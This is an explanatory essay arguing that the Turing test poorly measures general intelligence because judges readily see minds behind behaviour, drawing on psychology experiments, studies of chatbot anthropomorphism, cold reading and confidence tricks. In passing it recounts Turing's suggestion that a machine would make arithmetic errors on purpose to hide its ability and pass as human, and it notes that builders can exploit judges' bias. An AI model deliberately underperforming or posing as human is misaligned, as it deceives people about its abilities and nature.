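# Why the Turing test is an unreliable measure of general artificial intelligence: the part played by human attribution bias

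## What the Turing test is and what it is taken to show

The Turing test assesses machine intelligence through conversation alone. A human judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and then has to say which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. The British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing (1950) proposed the test, which he called the imitation game, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. People argued about it for decades while no machine could play it well. Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have now passed it.

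### The imitation game

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a question about a game. He wrote that answering the original question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

Only people play the first version of the game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, whom Turing calls the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y, and tries to work out from their answers which is the man. The man tries to mislead the judge. If asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can protest that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can type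 the same words.

Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether the judge will go wrong as often as before. He is not entirely clear about whom the machine has to imitate. Read literally, it pretends to be a woman, but eight pages later the other player is a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four different line-ups in Turing's paper, including one in which a machine imitates another machine. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), argues from Turing's other remarks that he more likely meant the machine to pose as a human being of either sex. Jones and Bergen ran their games that way.

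All messages travel as text, ideally by teleprinter, so that voice and looks cannot count, because Turing wanted to separate physical from intellectual capacities. The judge may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge ("Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry"), a chess endgame and a sum. The witness, as Turing calls a hidden party, takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because it would have to hide its accuracy to pass as human.

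### The criterion and the forecast

Turing predicted in his paper that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a guess about the technology of the year 2000 or so, though people often quote it as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the prediction from the test's criterion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise treats the time limit and the percentage as settings an experimenter can adjust. The test could be a good one even if Turing was badly wrong about the date.

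Gonçalves suggests that the forecast has endured because it is the least vague version of the question in the paper, and promoters of public contests needed something definite. Turing later gave a much longer timescale for a harder game with no questions barred. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

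Without Turing's forecast, the test has no set pass mark. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three ways of scoring it. Some people use the forecast's figures, which require judges to be wrong at least 30% of the time. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the judge. A third group returns to the original game with a man and a woman, and asks whether the machine fools judges as often as the man did. If the man fools judges in 20% of games and the machine fools them in 25%, the machine passes under the third rule but fails under the other two.

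Turing did not fix the length of a game or the number of games. He did specify the judges to some extent. They should be "average" and, he added in 1952, not experts on machines. The result of the test therefore depends partly on ordinary people's ideas about machines.

### Two witnesses or one

The 1952 discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* brought Turing together with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing described a different test there, in which a jury questions one hidden witness at a time. The witness is sometimes a man, and a machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. This is the two-party form, in which one judge questions one witness and gives a verdict of "human" or "machine". The 1950 game is the three-party form, and "Turing test" without qualification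 refers to the 1950 game.

Jones and Bergen explain why the two forms support different conclusions. A judge in the three-party form can compare each witness with a real person and knows that exactly one witness is a machine. A judge in the two-party form has only a mental picture of how people talk, and can call every witness human, in which case every machine passes, however weak. The judge can just as easily call every witness a machine. Turing worried that jurors might do this without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

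In the three-party form, an over-trusting judge has to choose between the two witnesses, so trusting both equally helps neither. The machine is scored by its win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen conclude that a machine with a good two-party score might be easily mistaken for a human, while a machine at 50% in the three-party form is indistinguishable from one. The second conclusion holds only for the judges tested and the time they were given.

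### From thinking to general intelligence

Turing proposed success in the game as a criterion for thinking, and he said on the radio that he did not want to define the word. Copeland uses breathing to explain the difference between a criterion and a definition. Anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can be alive without breathing spontaneously. Similarly, on Turing's proposal, a machine that plays well thinks, but one that plays badly may also think, perhaps in a way so unlike ours that it is immediately recognizable as a machine.

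Scholars disagree about how literally Turing meant all this. Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment meant to broaden people's idea of what a machine could be. He also says that nobody has yet run a real Turing test, because Turing regarded special coaching of the machine as cheating. This claim about coaching is hard to reconcile with Turing's phrase about a machine "programmed for playing the game", or with the radio discussion, in which he permitted the computer "all sorts of tricks".

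Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, starts from a 1948 report in which Turing described a chess-only precursor of the game. Turing wrote there that whether we call something intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes him to mean that being intelligent consists partly in how observers respond. If that is right, a judge's readiness to see a mind is part of what the test is about rather than a defect in it. But people who speak of general intelligence usually want to know what a machine can do, which is a different question from how it strikes people.

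People came to treat the Turing test as a measure of general intelligence, not just of thinking, because the interrogator could ask about anything. Turing thought that question and answer could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so a machine that passed would seem to need very wide abilities. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, attributes the test's lasting influence to the concrete goal it gave AI researchers, whose field had few agreed goals. Surveys such as *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) still trace the evaluation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to Turing, while also listing the test's drawbacks, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter version as a foundation for evaluating AGI.

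*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), opens by presenting Turing's question as one about "flexible, general cognitive competence". It argues that generally intelligent machines already exist, but does not base this on passing the Turing test alone. Johnson, who summarised the comment for the University of California, describes levels of evidence, with "Turing-test level" the lowest, and expert problem solving and revolutionary discoveries above it.

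There is no agreed definition of general intelligence to check these claims against. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When researchers in 2023 reported "sparks" of AGI in a language model, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The definitions gathered in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) range from OpenAI's, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, to a system of general scope that generalises well across goals and contexts.

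In this report, general intelligence means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals and solve new problems across many domains, as opposed to skill at one task. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else lacks it. Passing for human in a conversation is also a task, though an unusually broad one, and much of the dispute over the Turing test is about how broad it is.

### Four links from typed words to intelligence

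The Turing test leads to a claim about intelligence in four steps. First, the machine types messages. Second, the judge reads them and forms an impression of whether a person is there. Third, the judge turns that impression into a verdict. Fourth, somebody, usually the experimenter or a reader of the results, draws a conclusion about the machine's intelligence from many verdicts. A false positive, where a machine that lacks general intelligence passes, or a false negative, where a machine that has it fails, can begin at any of these steps.

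A programmer can make a machine seem more widely competent than it is by writing stock replies in advance, or by having it pose as a foreigner who knows little of local life. But an able machine may reveal that it is a machine by answering too fast or too well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so loses as soon as the judge asks whether it is a machine. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) grants that machines may fail for reasons irrelevant to intelligence.

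A judge's impression of a machine depends partly on the judge. A judge may read sympathy into a stock phrase or wit into a non sequitur, and so credit the machine with understanding that its words don't show. A judge who expects machines to be stiff and literal may also dismiss a capable one because it writes that way.

Verdicts are also hard to interpret because the judge must answer even when guessing. If judges recognise the machine in 40% of games and guess at random in the other 60%, they will be wrong in half of that 60%, or 30% of all games, which is the error rate in Turing's forecast. In the three-party form, the verdict also depends on the human witness. A mediocre machine can win because the person is bored and curt, and a good machine can lose because the person is lively. Turing's cautious jurors, who say "machine" whatever they read, would fail even a machine that talked well.

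Even if every verdict were careful, inferring general intelligence from a pass would need an argument. Five minutes of small talk touches few domains, and ability in the rest has to be extrapolated. The New Atlantis essay objects that Turing merely asserts that a machine that convinces judges is thinking. The Stanford entry, by contrast, holds that we have at least a *prima facie* reason to credit a machine with intelligence if it repeatedly survives questioning by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. Failing the test does not show that a machine has no intelligence, and Turing never claimed that it did. He claimed only that success is enough for thinking, so false positives damage his proposal but false negatives do not.

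### Reliability and validity

Psychologists want a test to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results when repeated under the same conditions, and valid, meaning that it measures what its users say it measures. If a school marked essays by counting the words, any two teachers would give an essay the same mark, so the marking would be almost perfectly reliable. Its validity as a measure of good writing would be poor, though probably not zero, since pupils with more to say often write more. The validity would fall further once pupils found out how they were marked and started padding their essays.

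The Turing test could lack reliability or validity. If one group of judges passes a machine and a similar group fails it, the test has a reliability problem, which larger samples and fixed procedures may help fix. Poor validity is harder to fix. A machine could win at the same rate every month with every sort of judge, and that rate might still measure its skill at seeming human rather than its general intelligence. In everyday speech, people would call such a test unreliable even though its scores are consistent.

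The thesis is that the Turing test is a poor measure of general intelligence, in large part because it relies on human judges, who tend to assume a mind behind behaviour. Conmen, psychics and stage magicians have long used that tendency, and a machine or its builders can too. A pass may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the machine. A machine that passes may still have general intelligence, but the pass is weak evidence for it.

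## Why people assume a mind behind behaviour

We can't see other people's beliefs or wishes, so we infer them from what people do and say, usually so quickly that we don't notice. A judge in the Turing test has to do the same from typed words alone. How much this habit misleads the judge depends on how little it takes to trigger it and on what can restrain it.

### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, you use the laws of physics, as when you expect a dropped cup to fall. In the design stance, you expect a thing to do what it was built to do, so you can press the button on a coffee machine and expect coffee without knowing anything about the pump. In the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances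 towards AI systems*, quote Dennett's 1971 account of this method, in which you credit the system with certain information and goals, then work out the most reasonable thing for it to do.

Dennett's example is a chess computer. A player who tried to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits would never finish, and even its programmers would struggle to predict it from the code. But a player who assumes that the computer wants to win can ignore most of the legal moves. Eisenkoeck (2019), in a psychology thesis on how people judge intentions, stresses how much time and energy this saves. The player doesn't have to believe that the computer really wants to win, because the assumption is useful as long as its predictions are right often enough.

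Taking the intentional stance isn't a mistake in itself. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett sets aside whether a computer could be conscious or have thoughts, and says that some computers are intentional systems simply because the stance is the most efficient way to predict them. The mistake is to conclude, because treating a system as an agent works, that it understands us or is a person. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, points out that this doesn't follow, since every person is an intentional system but some intentional systems, such as a chess computer, are not persons.

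In 2023 Dennett wrote an alarmed essay for *The Atlantic* about our inclination to treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person. In the passage Schliesser quotes, he calls this inclination "easy to invoke and almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

Larghi and Datteri think people can also explain a machine's behaviour without attributing beliefs to it. In their example, a man asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and gets Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might say that the speaker thought he wanted Dylan, or he might suppose that the part that turns speech into text garbled his request. They suggest that ordinary people sometimes reason in the second way, but leave it to experiments to find out how often. They also warn against taking people's words too literally. If the man shouts "You did not understand my request!", he may not believe that the speaker ever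 understands anything. That warning applies to much of the evidence on this subject, which consists of what people say.

### Triangles that fight

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

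Only one woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room from the man she dislikes and then escapes with the other.

Heider and Simmel asked a further 36 women more leading questions, such as what kind of person the big triangle was. Thirty-five called it aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar. Another 44 women saw the film backwards, and all but two still described human actions. Their stories varied much more, and in one the rectangle becomes a cell representing Fate, which Man keeps struggling out of. Women who saw the film forwards largely agreed about who attacked whom, because the movements (which shape hits, which retreats, which two leave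 together) allowed few other readings.

Presumably none of these students believed that cardboard could get angry. Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the disc, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. The film is good evidence that people take the intentional stance readily, on very little information, but poor evidence that they end up with false beliefs. Many later researchers kept using the same black-and-white film, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, so much of the later work depends on one set of movements.

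### On purpose or by accident

In *It's no accident*, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset (2008) looked for the same habit in judgements about people. She proposed that we assume every action is intentional by default, and that we need extra thought to conclude that it was an accident. Her participants read short sentences such as "She broke the vase" and marked each action as done on purpose or by accident. Half had 2.4 seconds per sentence and the others had 5 seconds. If "on purpose" is the automatic answer, people with less time should give it more often.

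In an experiment by Rosset, people judged sentences describing acts that could be deliberate but usually aren't. Eisenkoeck reports that the hurried group called 22% of them intentional, against 15% for the group with more time. Rosset also asked people to describe the ambiguous actions in their own words, without mentioning accidents, and they mostly described deliberate acts. Eisenkoeck also describes a later experiment by Bègue and colleagues, in which drunk participants saw more intention in ambiguous acts than sober ones did.

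Even the hurried group, though, called nearly four in five of these acts accidental. Rosset's case for a default rests on the difference between the groups, which has not replicated reliably. Hughes, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that time pressure did not make people more likely to call ambiguous actions intentional. Eisenkoeck counts their results as a partial replication, noting that Hughes and colleagues had a smaller sample and analysed the data differently.

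Eisenkoeck then repeated the experiment online with 294 people and got 32% for the hurried group and 27% for the others. Part of this gap could come from carelessness. Someone who guesses will answer "on purpose" half the time, which pulls low percentages up towards 50 and high ones down. The hurried group was closer to 50% on every type of sentence. They called plainly accidental acts, such as sneezing from allergies, deliberate 12% of the time, against 5% for the others, and plainly deliberate acts, such as baking a cake, deliberate 91% of the time, against 96%.

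To deal with this, Eisenkoeck excluded everyone who got more than one of the plain sentences wrong. Among the 207 people left, the hurried group still saw more intention in the probably accidental acts (28% against 23%), but the two groups now agreed about the probably deliberate ones. This looks like a real but small bias.

The wording may also have influenced people. English speakers tend to mark accidents with phrases such as "by mistake", so "She broke the vase" on its own may sound deliberate. Moore and Pope (2014), whose experiment Eisenkoeck describes, avoided this problem by using a video of a hand. They strapped one finger to a key and told viewers that sometimes the person pressed the key and sometimes a hidden pulley pulled it down. In fact, the pulley moved the key every time. Viewers judged 64% of the movements intentional.

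*Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* repeats the finger experiment online with 323 people, who judged 61% of the movements intentional. The researchers also gave some viewers a memory task at the same time. If people need spare mental capacity to override an automatic judgement of "on purpose", viewers doing the task should judge more movements intentional. The figures were 59% with no memory task, 61% with an easy one and 63% with a hard one, and differences that small could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that Rosset's model needs revising. They suggest that people's quick answer might be "on purpose" for some actions and "by accident" for others, depending on context and past experience.

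Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. Across five studies, they found that people judged simple, concrete behaviours to be intentional whatever they learned about the person's state of mind. They argue that people reason differently about behaviour described more abstractly.

All these experiments are about human actions, and nobody doubted that whoever broke the vase had a mind, so they don't show that people see minds in machines. But they suggest that a judge who half believes a witness is human might take an odd reply for a joke or a deliberate evasion when the program has failed to process the question correctly.

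### Why some people see more minds than others

People see minds in some things and not others, and some people see them more readily than others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains this variation with three factors. The first, elicited agent knowledge, is how easily our knowledge of people comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the thing in front of us. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and explain what the thing is doing. The third, sociality motivation, is the wish for company.

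A chatbot readily brings to mind what we know about people, because nearly everything we know about conversation comes from talking to them. An engineer who has seen the characteristic errors of language models can also draw on that experience. Judges also have a strong motive to make sense of a witness, because the experimenter has asked them to. The wish for company probably affects a judge in a five-minute game less than it affects a lonely person who talks to the same chatbot every evening. If Epley and colleagues are right, two judges could read the same transcript and disagree for reasons unrelated to the machine.

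Culture may also affect how people attribute minds to robots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Spatola and colleagues of people's reactions to scenes of humans with robots. Some participants held animistic beliefs, meaning they thought of objects or natural things as having life or spirit. Among East Asian participants, these beliefs were associated with attributing more thought to robots but no more emotion, while among Western participants they were associated with attributing more emotion but no more thought.

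### The cost of missing an agent

One explanation for this habit comes from the study of religion. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that when we can't tell whether an agent is present, it is safer to assume that one is, because missing a real predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator does little harm. Justin Barrett built on this and proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that detects agents too readily.

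It helps to put numbers on this. Suppose that missing a real agent costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is there, given everything you know at that moment. If you assume that nothing is there, your expected cost is 100*p*. If you assume that something is there, you pay 1 whenever you are wrong, so your expected cost is 1 − *p*. It is cheaper to assume an agent when

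1 − *p* < 100*p*,

which means whenever *p* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%.

Suppose predators cause 20 of every thousand rustles in the grass, and all the rustles sound alike. Count each false alarm as 1 unit of harm and each missed predator as 100. Someone who runs every time has 980 false alarms, for 980 units of harm, while someone who never runs misses 20 predators, for 2,000 units. The runner does much better despite being wrong 98% of the time. When one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, we should expect a sound policy to produce frequent errors, so the errors alone don't show that the policy is faulty.

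Eisenkoeck links this bias to error management theory, which the psychologists Haselton and Buss developed to explain how biases evolve. Such a bias can evolve when the signal is uncertain and one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Eisenkoeck thinks other people's behaviour meets both conditions, since we often can't tell what someone intends, and failing to notice an intention can be worse than imagining one.

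The figures of 100 for missing a real agent and 1 for a false alarm are only illustrative, and nobody can measure how much false alarms harmed our ancestors. An animal that bolts at every rustle eats less and tires sooner. If a false alarm did 20 units of harm instead of 1, assuming an agent would make sense only when the probability of one was above 20/120, or about 17%.

The calculation is also about what to do rather than what to believe. You can run from a rustle without believing there is a lion, just as you can take an umbrella on a day you expect to stay dry. So the argument explains jumpiness better than it explains a sincere conviction that a chatbot understands you. Even if evolution made us quick to suspect a hidden animal, it isn't obvious why that should make us credit a piece of text with wit or good judgement.

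Experimental evidence also counts against an alarm with a fixed setting. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, describe a study in which Andersen and colleagues sent people through an empty virtual forest to look for other beings. The researchers told some participants that they had a 95% chance of meeting someone and others that the chance was 5%. They also filled the forest with mist for some of the walks. People reported more beings in the mist, but what the researchers had told them had a larger effect.

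The cost argument is consistent with this, because *p* is supposed to depend on what a person already knows. But that dependence makes the habit much more adjustable than the word "device" suggests. Reinecke and colleagues, who do think that over-sensitive agent detection helps explain how people react to chatbots, compare the present to the misty forest because people are unsure what language models are and so rely heavily on their expectations.

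### Conversation as a sign of a mind

Few things make us as likely to think someone is there as getting an answer. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur. The box beeped back in turn, as if in conversation. When it later swivelled to the left or right, the infants looked the same way, which they do with people but not with ordinary objects. Taking turns in a conversation was enough to produce this response, even though the box didn't resemble any creature they knew.

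For most of history, anyone who assumed that a fluent correspondent was a person would almost always have been right. Freire and colleagues recount that Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations. He didn't believe a machine could do this, and none did for three centuries after him.

Fluent conversation no longer implies a human author, because language models can produce it too. Text that is coherent, refers to its own author and responds to what you said gives a strong impression of a mind, whether or not it is good evidence for one. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add that the impression isn't always mistaken. A machine that can converse on any subject may have some of the abilities people attribute to it, and the only way to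 find out is to examine those abilities one by one.

The tendency to assume a mind behind behaviour is a problem for the Turing test. The test removes faces and voices so that appearances won't sway judges, but it keeps conversation, which may be the strongest cue that a mind is present.

### What people think language models can do

In a survey published in 2024, Colombatto and Fleming asked people directly which mental capacities, including consciousness, they attribute to ChatGPT. Reinecke and colleagues cite it as evidence that people anthropomorphise the system. People's answers fell along two dimensions, intelligence (such as reasoning and planning) and experience (such as emotions and consciousness), rather than on a single scale of how much ChatGPT is like a person.

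In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues tested how easily people's beliefs about the mental capacities of language models change. Their 470 participants were American adults who knew little about AI. Three groups each watched a different video of less than five minutes, and a fourth group watched none. The first video explained that language models predict the next word, the second gave tips for using them as tools, and the third presented them as companions, comparing talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". All participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from remembering to feeling love, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

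| What people watched | Average rating over all 40 capacities |
|---|---|
| No video | 2.89 |
| Models as machines | 2.80 |
| Models as tools | 2.90 |
| Models as companions | 3.37 |

The companion video raised the average rating by about half a point, while the other two videos made almost no difference. The one explaining that the model only predicts words lowered ratings by less than a tenth of a point, which is well within the noise. It seems to be easier to persuade people to see a mind than to persuade them not to, though the group who saw no video already gave low ratings, which left little room for a decrease.

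Some of the rise may be politeness. Chen and colleagues asked their questions straight after the video, and people who have just heard that language models are social agents may repeat it. But the questions also covered many capacities that weren't mentioned in the video, so the participants were at least extending the idea themselves.

The ratings also differed greatly between kinds of capacity. Capacities labelled "mind", such as remembering things and making choices, averaged 4.68. Those labelled "heart", such as pride and embarrassment, averaged 2.63, and those labelled "body", such as hunger and fear, averaged 1.66. The labels are a little misleading, because Chen and colleagues took them from an earlier study of how people rate many kinds of beings. "Being conscious" and "having thoughts" count as body, for instance, while "doing computations" counts as heart. Even so, participants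 generally thought that language models could remember and choose, and mostly doubted that they could feel anything.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found this distinction in people's behaviour too. Their 410 participants rated the mental capacities of a language model, then made a series of decisions that they could change after seeing a model's advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice much more, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience followed it less, if anything. Because the study measured these beliefs without trying to change them, it can't show that believing a machine has feelings makes people distrust it. But these opposite relationships would be hard to explain if people judged machines on a single scale from "mere machine" to "just like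 a person".

The judge in a Turing test has to reduce all their impressions of the witnesses to a single answer about which one is human. The judge may well rely on signs of feeling, such as boredom or a grudge, because people doubt that machines have feelings. A witness that seems extremely intelligent but unfeeling could strike the judge as an obvious machine. The verdict would then depend mostly on how much the witness seems to feel, while the people who cite the result want to know about intelligence.

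### When people see too little

The same habits can also lead people to miss a mind that is there. Schliesser notes that people have regularly treated other people and animals as things and instruments. People can do this even when they have enough evidence of a mind. The intentional stance is hard to resist, but people can evidently still refuse to act on it.

Some of the experiments also hint at this. Hughes and colleagues found that their participants responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones, which is the reverse of what we'd expect if people always started by assuming an action was intentional. In the virtual forest, the people who expected to meet almost nobody reported fewer beings. They were right, because the forest was empty, but if someone had been there, the same low expectation would presumably have made that person easier to miss.

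These experiments didn't involve typed conversation, so applying them to a judge takes some guesswork, but weighing the harm from each kind of error gives a rough idea of what to expect. It makes sense to assume a mind when its probability is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss. In the grass, *M* is enormous, so the threshold is tiny. But Turing worried about jurors who would hate to be fooled by a machine. For someone who minds being fooled three times as much as insulting a real person, *F* is 3 and *M* is 1, so the threshold is 75%. That juror will call a witness a machine even when it is twice as likely to be a person.

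A judge's expectations, and their fear of mistaking a machine for a human or a human for a machine, matter most in the two-party form of the test, where they can bias the verdict before the witness types anything. In the three-party form, the judge decides which of two witnesses is the human, so every wrong verdict involves both mistakes, and it makes no difference which one the judge minds more.

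## How conmen, psychics and stage magicians exploit that assumption

Psychics, conmen and stage magicians make a living from people's habit of assuming a mind behind behaviour. A psychic relies on clients to assume that a remark that fits them is based on knowledge of them. A conman relies on his victim to assume that people's apparent purposes are their real ones, and a magician relies on the audience to assume that a gesture is the action it looks like. These assumptions are usually correct, so people rarely check them.

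### Cold reading

Cold reading is a technique for seeming to know a stranger's character and history. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, mediums were using the term by 1924 for customers who walk in "cold", meaning that the fortune-teller has never met them.

The simplest way to exploit this assumption takes no skill. A graphologist in a night club once told the psychologist Bertram Forer that handwriting analysis must be scientific, because clients agreed with their readings. Forer answered that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. He showed this with 39 students in his introductory psychology class (*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, 1949). He gave them a personality test and promised each of them a personal sketch. A week later, each student received a typed page with their name and the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical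 of yourself." Forer had taken most of the statements from a newsstand astrology book.

Before he told them this, the students rated the test and the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Rating | Students giving it to the test | Students giving it to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The students marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves, and they were probably right about most of them. But they mistakenly thought this showed that the test worked. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, so a worthless test that described everyone as self-critical would still be right about 38 people in 39. If you think there is a 50% chance that the test works, and that a working test is never wrong, then being correctly described as self-critical should raise your confidence in the test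 to just under 51%.

The students' ratings of the test also had little to do with how many statements they accepted. One student accepted only five and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4.

A judge in the Turing test can make the same mistake. "Ha, I know exactly what you mean" works as a reply to almost any message, so it is very weak evidence that the witness understood what the judge wrote.

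The supposed source of a reading also affects how accurate people think it is. The psychologist Ray Hyman, who had read palms for money as a teenager, gave Forer's sketch to students at Harvard. He told half of them that it came from an astrologer and the others that it came from a new test, the "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". Hyman (1977) reports in *Cold Reading* that both groups agreed with the individual statements equally, but the second group rated the sketch as a whole more highly. The astrology group pointed out that the statements would fit anyone, while the other group thought that they had received an accurate portrait.

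Hyman also describes an experiment in which Sundberg gave 44 students two personality sketches each, one written by two experienced psychologists from the student's own results on a standard personality test and the other a fake. When asked which described them better, 26 students chose the fake. Hyman concludes that generalities are more persuasive than accurate descriptions, but 26 out of 44 is close to chance. The safer conclusion is that clients can't tell a real description from a fake one, so their approval doesn't show that a description is accurate.

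A skilled character reader also makes real inferences. In a story from the 1930s that Hyman retells, a young woman came to a reader wearing expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind advertised for people with foot trouble. He guessed correctly that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He was also right that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about marrying so soon. He had no psychic powers, but he was clever and observant, so a client who thought he had an unusual mind would have been partly right.

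Most readers also use a stock of statements that are hard to get wrong:

| Kind of statement | Example | Why it seems accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Forer or Barnum statement | "You can be hard on yourself." | Nearly everyone agrees with it |
| Rainbow ruse | "You're patient, but you have a temper if someone pushes you." | It covers a trait and its opposite |
| Vanishing negative | "You don't play an instrument, do you?" | The reader can follow "no" with "I didn't think so" and "yes" with "I thought so" |
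| Statistical guess | "There's a box of old photographs you've been meaning to sort out." | It is true of many homes |
| Shotgunning | A rapid series of names, dates and illnesses | The client remembers the one that fitted |
| Fishing | "Why am I seeing a uniform?" | The client explains, and the reader repeats the explanation later |

A psychic might tell a client in her sixties that he senses an older man whose name begins with J, or possibly G. She says her father was called George. The psychic says George had trouble with his chest, and she says no, it was a stroke, though he did smoke. "Yes, the smoking," says the psychic. "He knows he should have stopped." Then he asks her why he keeps seeing water, and she remembers that her father used to take her fishing on a lake. That evening she tells a friend that the psychic knew her father's name, knew that he smoked and even knew about the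 lake. But the psychic had come up with only two letters, a wrong illness and the word "water".

Hyman once watched a client do 75% of the talking during a tea-leaf reading. When he questioned her afterwards, she insisted that she hadn't said a word. His most important advice to would-be readers is to get the client's cooperation in advance, by explaining that the reading depends on the client's effort to relate it to their own life. This makes the client search their memory for a match, and gives the reader an excuse if the client doesn't find one.

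People who give readings can fool themselves too. After a few years of reading palms, Hyman came to believe in palmistry. A professional mentalist suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their lines indicated. The reversed readings were just as successful, so his clients' satisfaction had never been evidence for palmistry.

Clients make sense of a reading by adding context, as we always have to do with what people say, so Hyman doesn't think they are stupid. He compares this to an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited people to ask a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers followed a table of random numbers, but the typical participant was sure that the counsellor understood the problem. Hyman also calls a simple therapist program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum "a primitive cold reader", because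 it fed people's own statements back to them.

### The confidence trick

The American linguist David Maurer studied the slang of professional swindlers, and in *The Big Con* (1940) he described how they worked. One of their most elaborate schemes was "the wire". A swindler befriends a prosperous traveller, known as the mark, and introduces him to a man who claims to work for a telegraph company. This man says he can delay the results of horse races for a few minutes, long enough to bet on a horse that has already won. The mark tries it at a betting shop where the clerks and the other gamblers all belong to the gang, and he wins. He then fetches a large sum from home, bets it all, and loses it because of an apparent misunderstanding about the instructions.

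The false purpose, cheating the bookmaker, explains everything the mark sees. The telegraph man is nervous because he could lose his job, and everyone whispers because the scheme is illegal. The mark may be very suspicious, but the story casts the bookmaker as the victim. Goffman's *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952) explains that the mark knows the gamble is fixed and is wrong only about whom it favours.

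Honest behaviour doesn't help the mark spot a conman either. *Cooling the Mark Out* (Healy, 2002) quotes Goffman as saying that a conman must take care not to seem like one, and that an honest merchant with equally wary customers would have to take the same care. The human witness in a Turing test is in the merchant's position, because a machine can type any reassurance that a person can.

Goffman, a sociologist, thought that a con relies largely on the mark's own motives. The mark wants easy money and wants to prove that he is shrewd. Once he has invested, he can't take his doubts seriously without doubting his own judgement. After he loses, one of the swindlers may stay behind to console him so that he doesn't go to the police. This is called "cooling the mark out".

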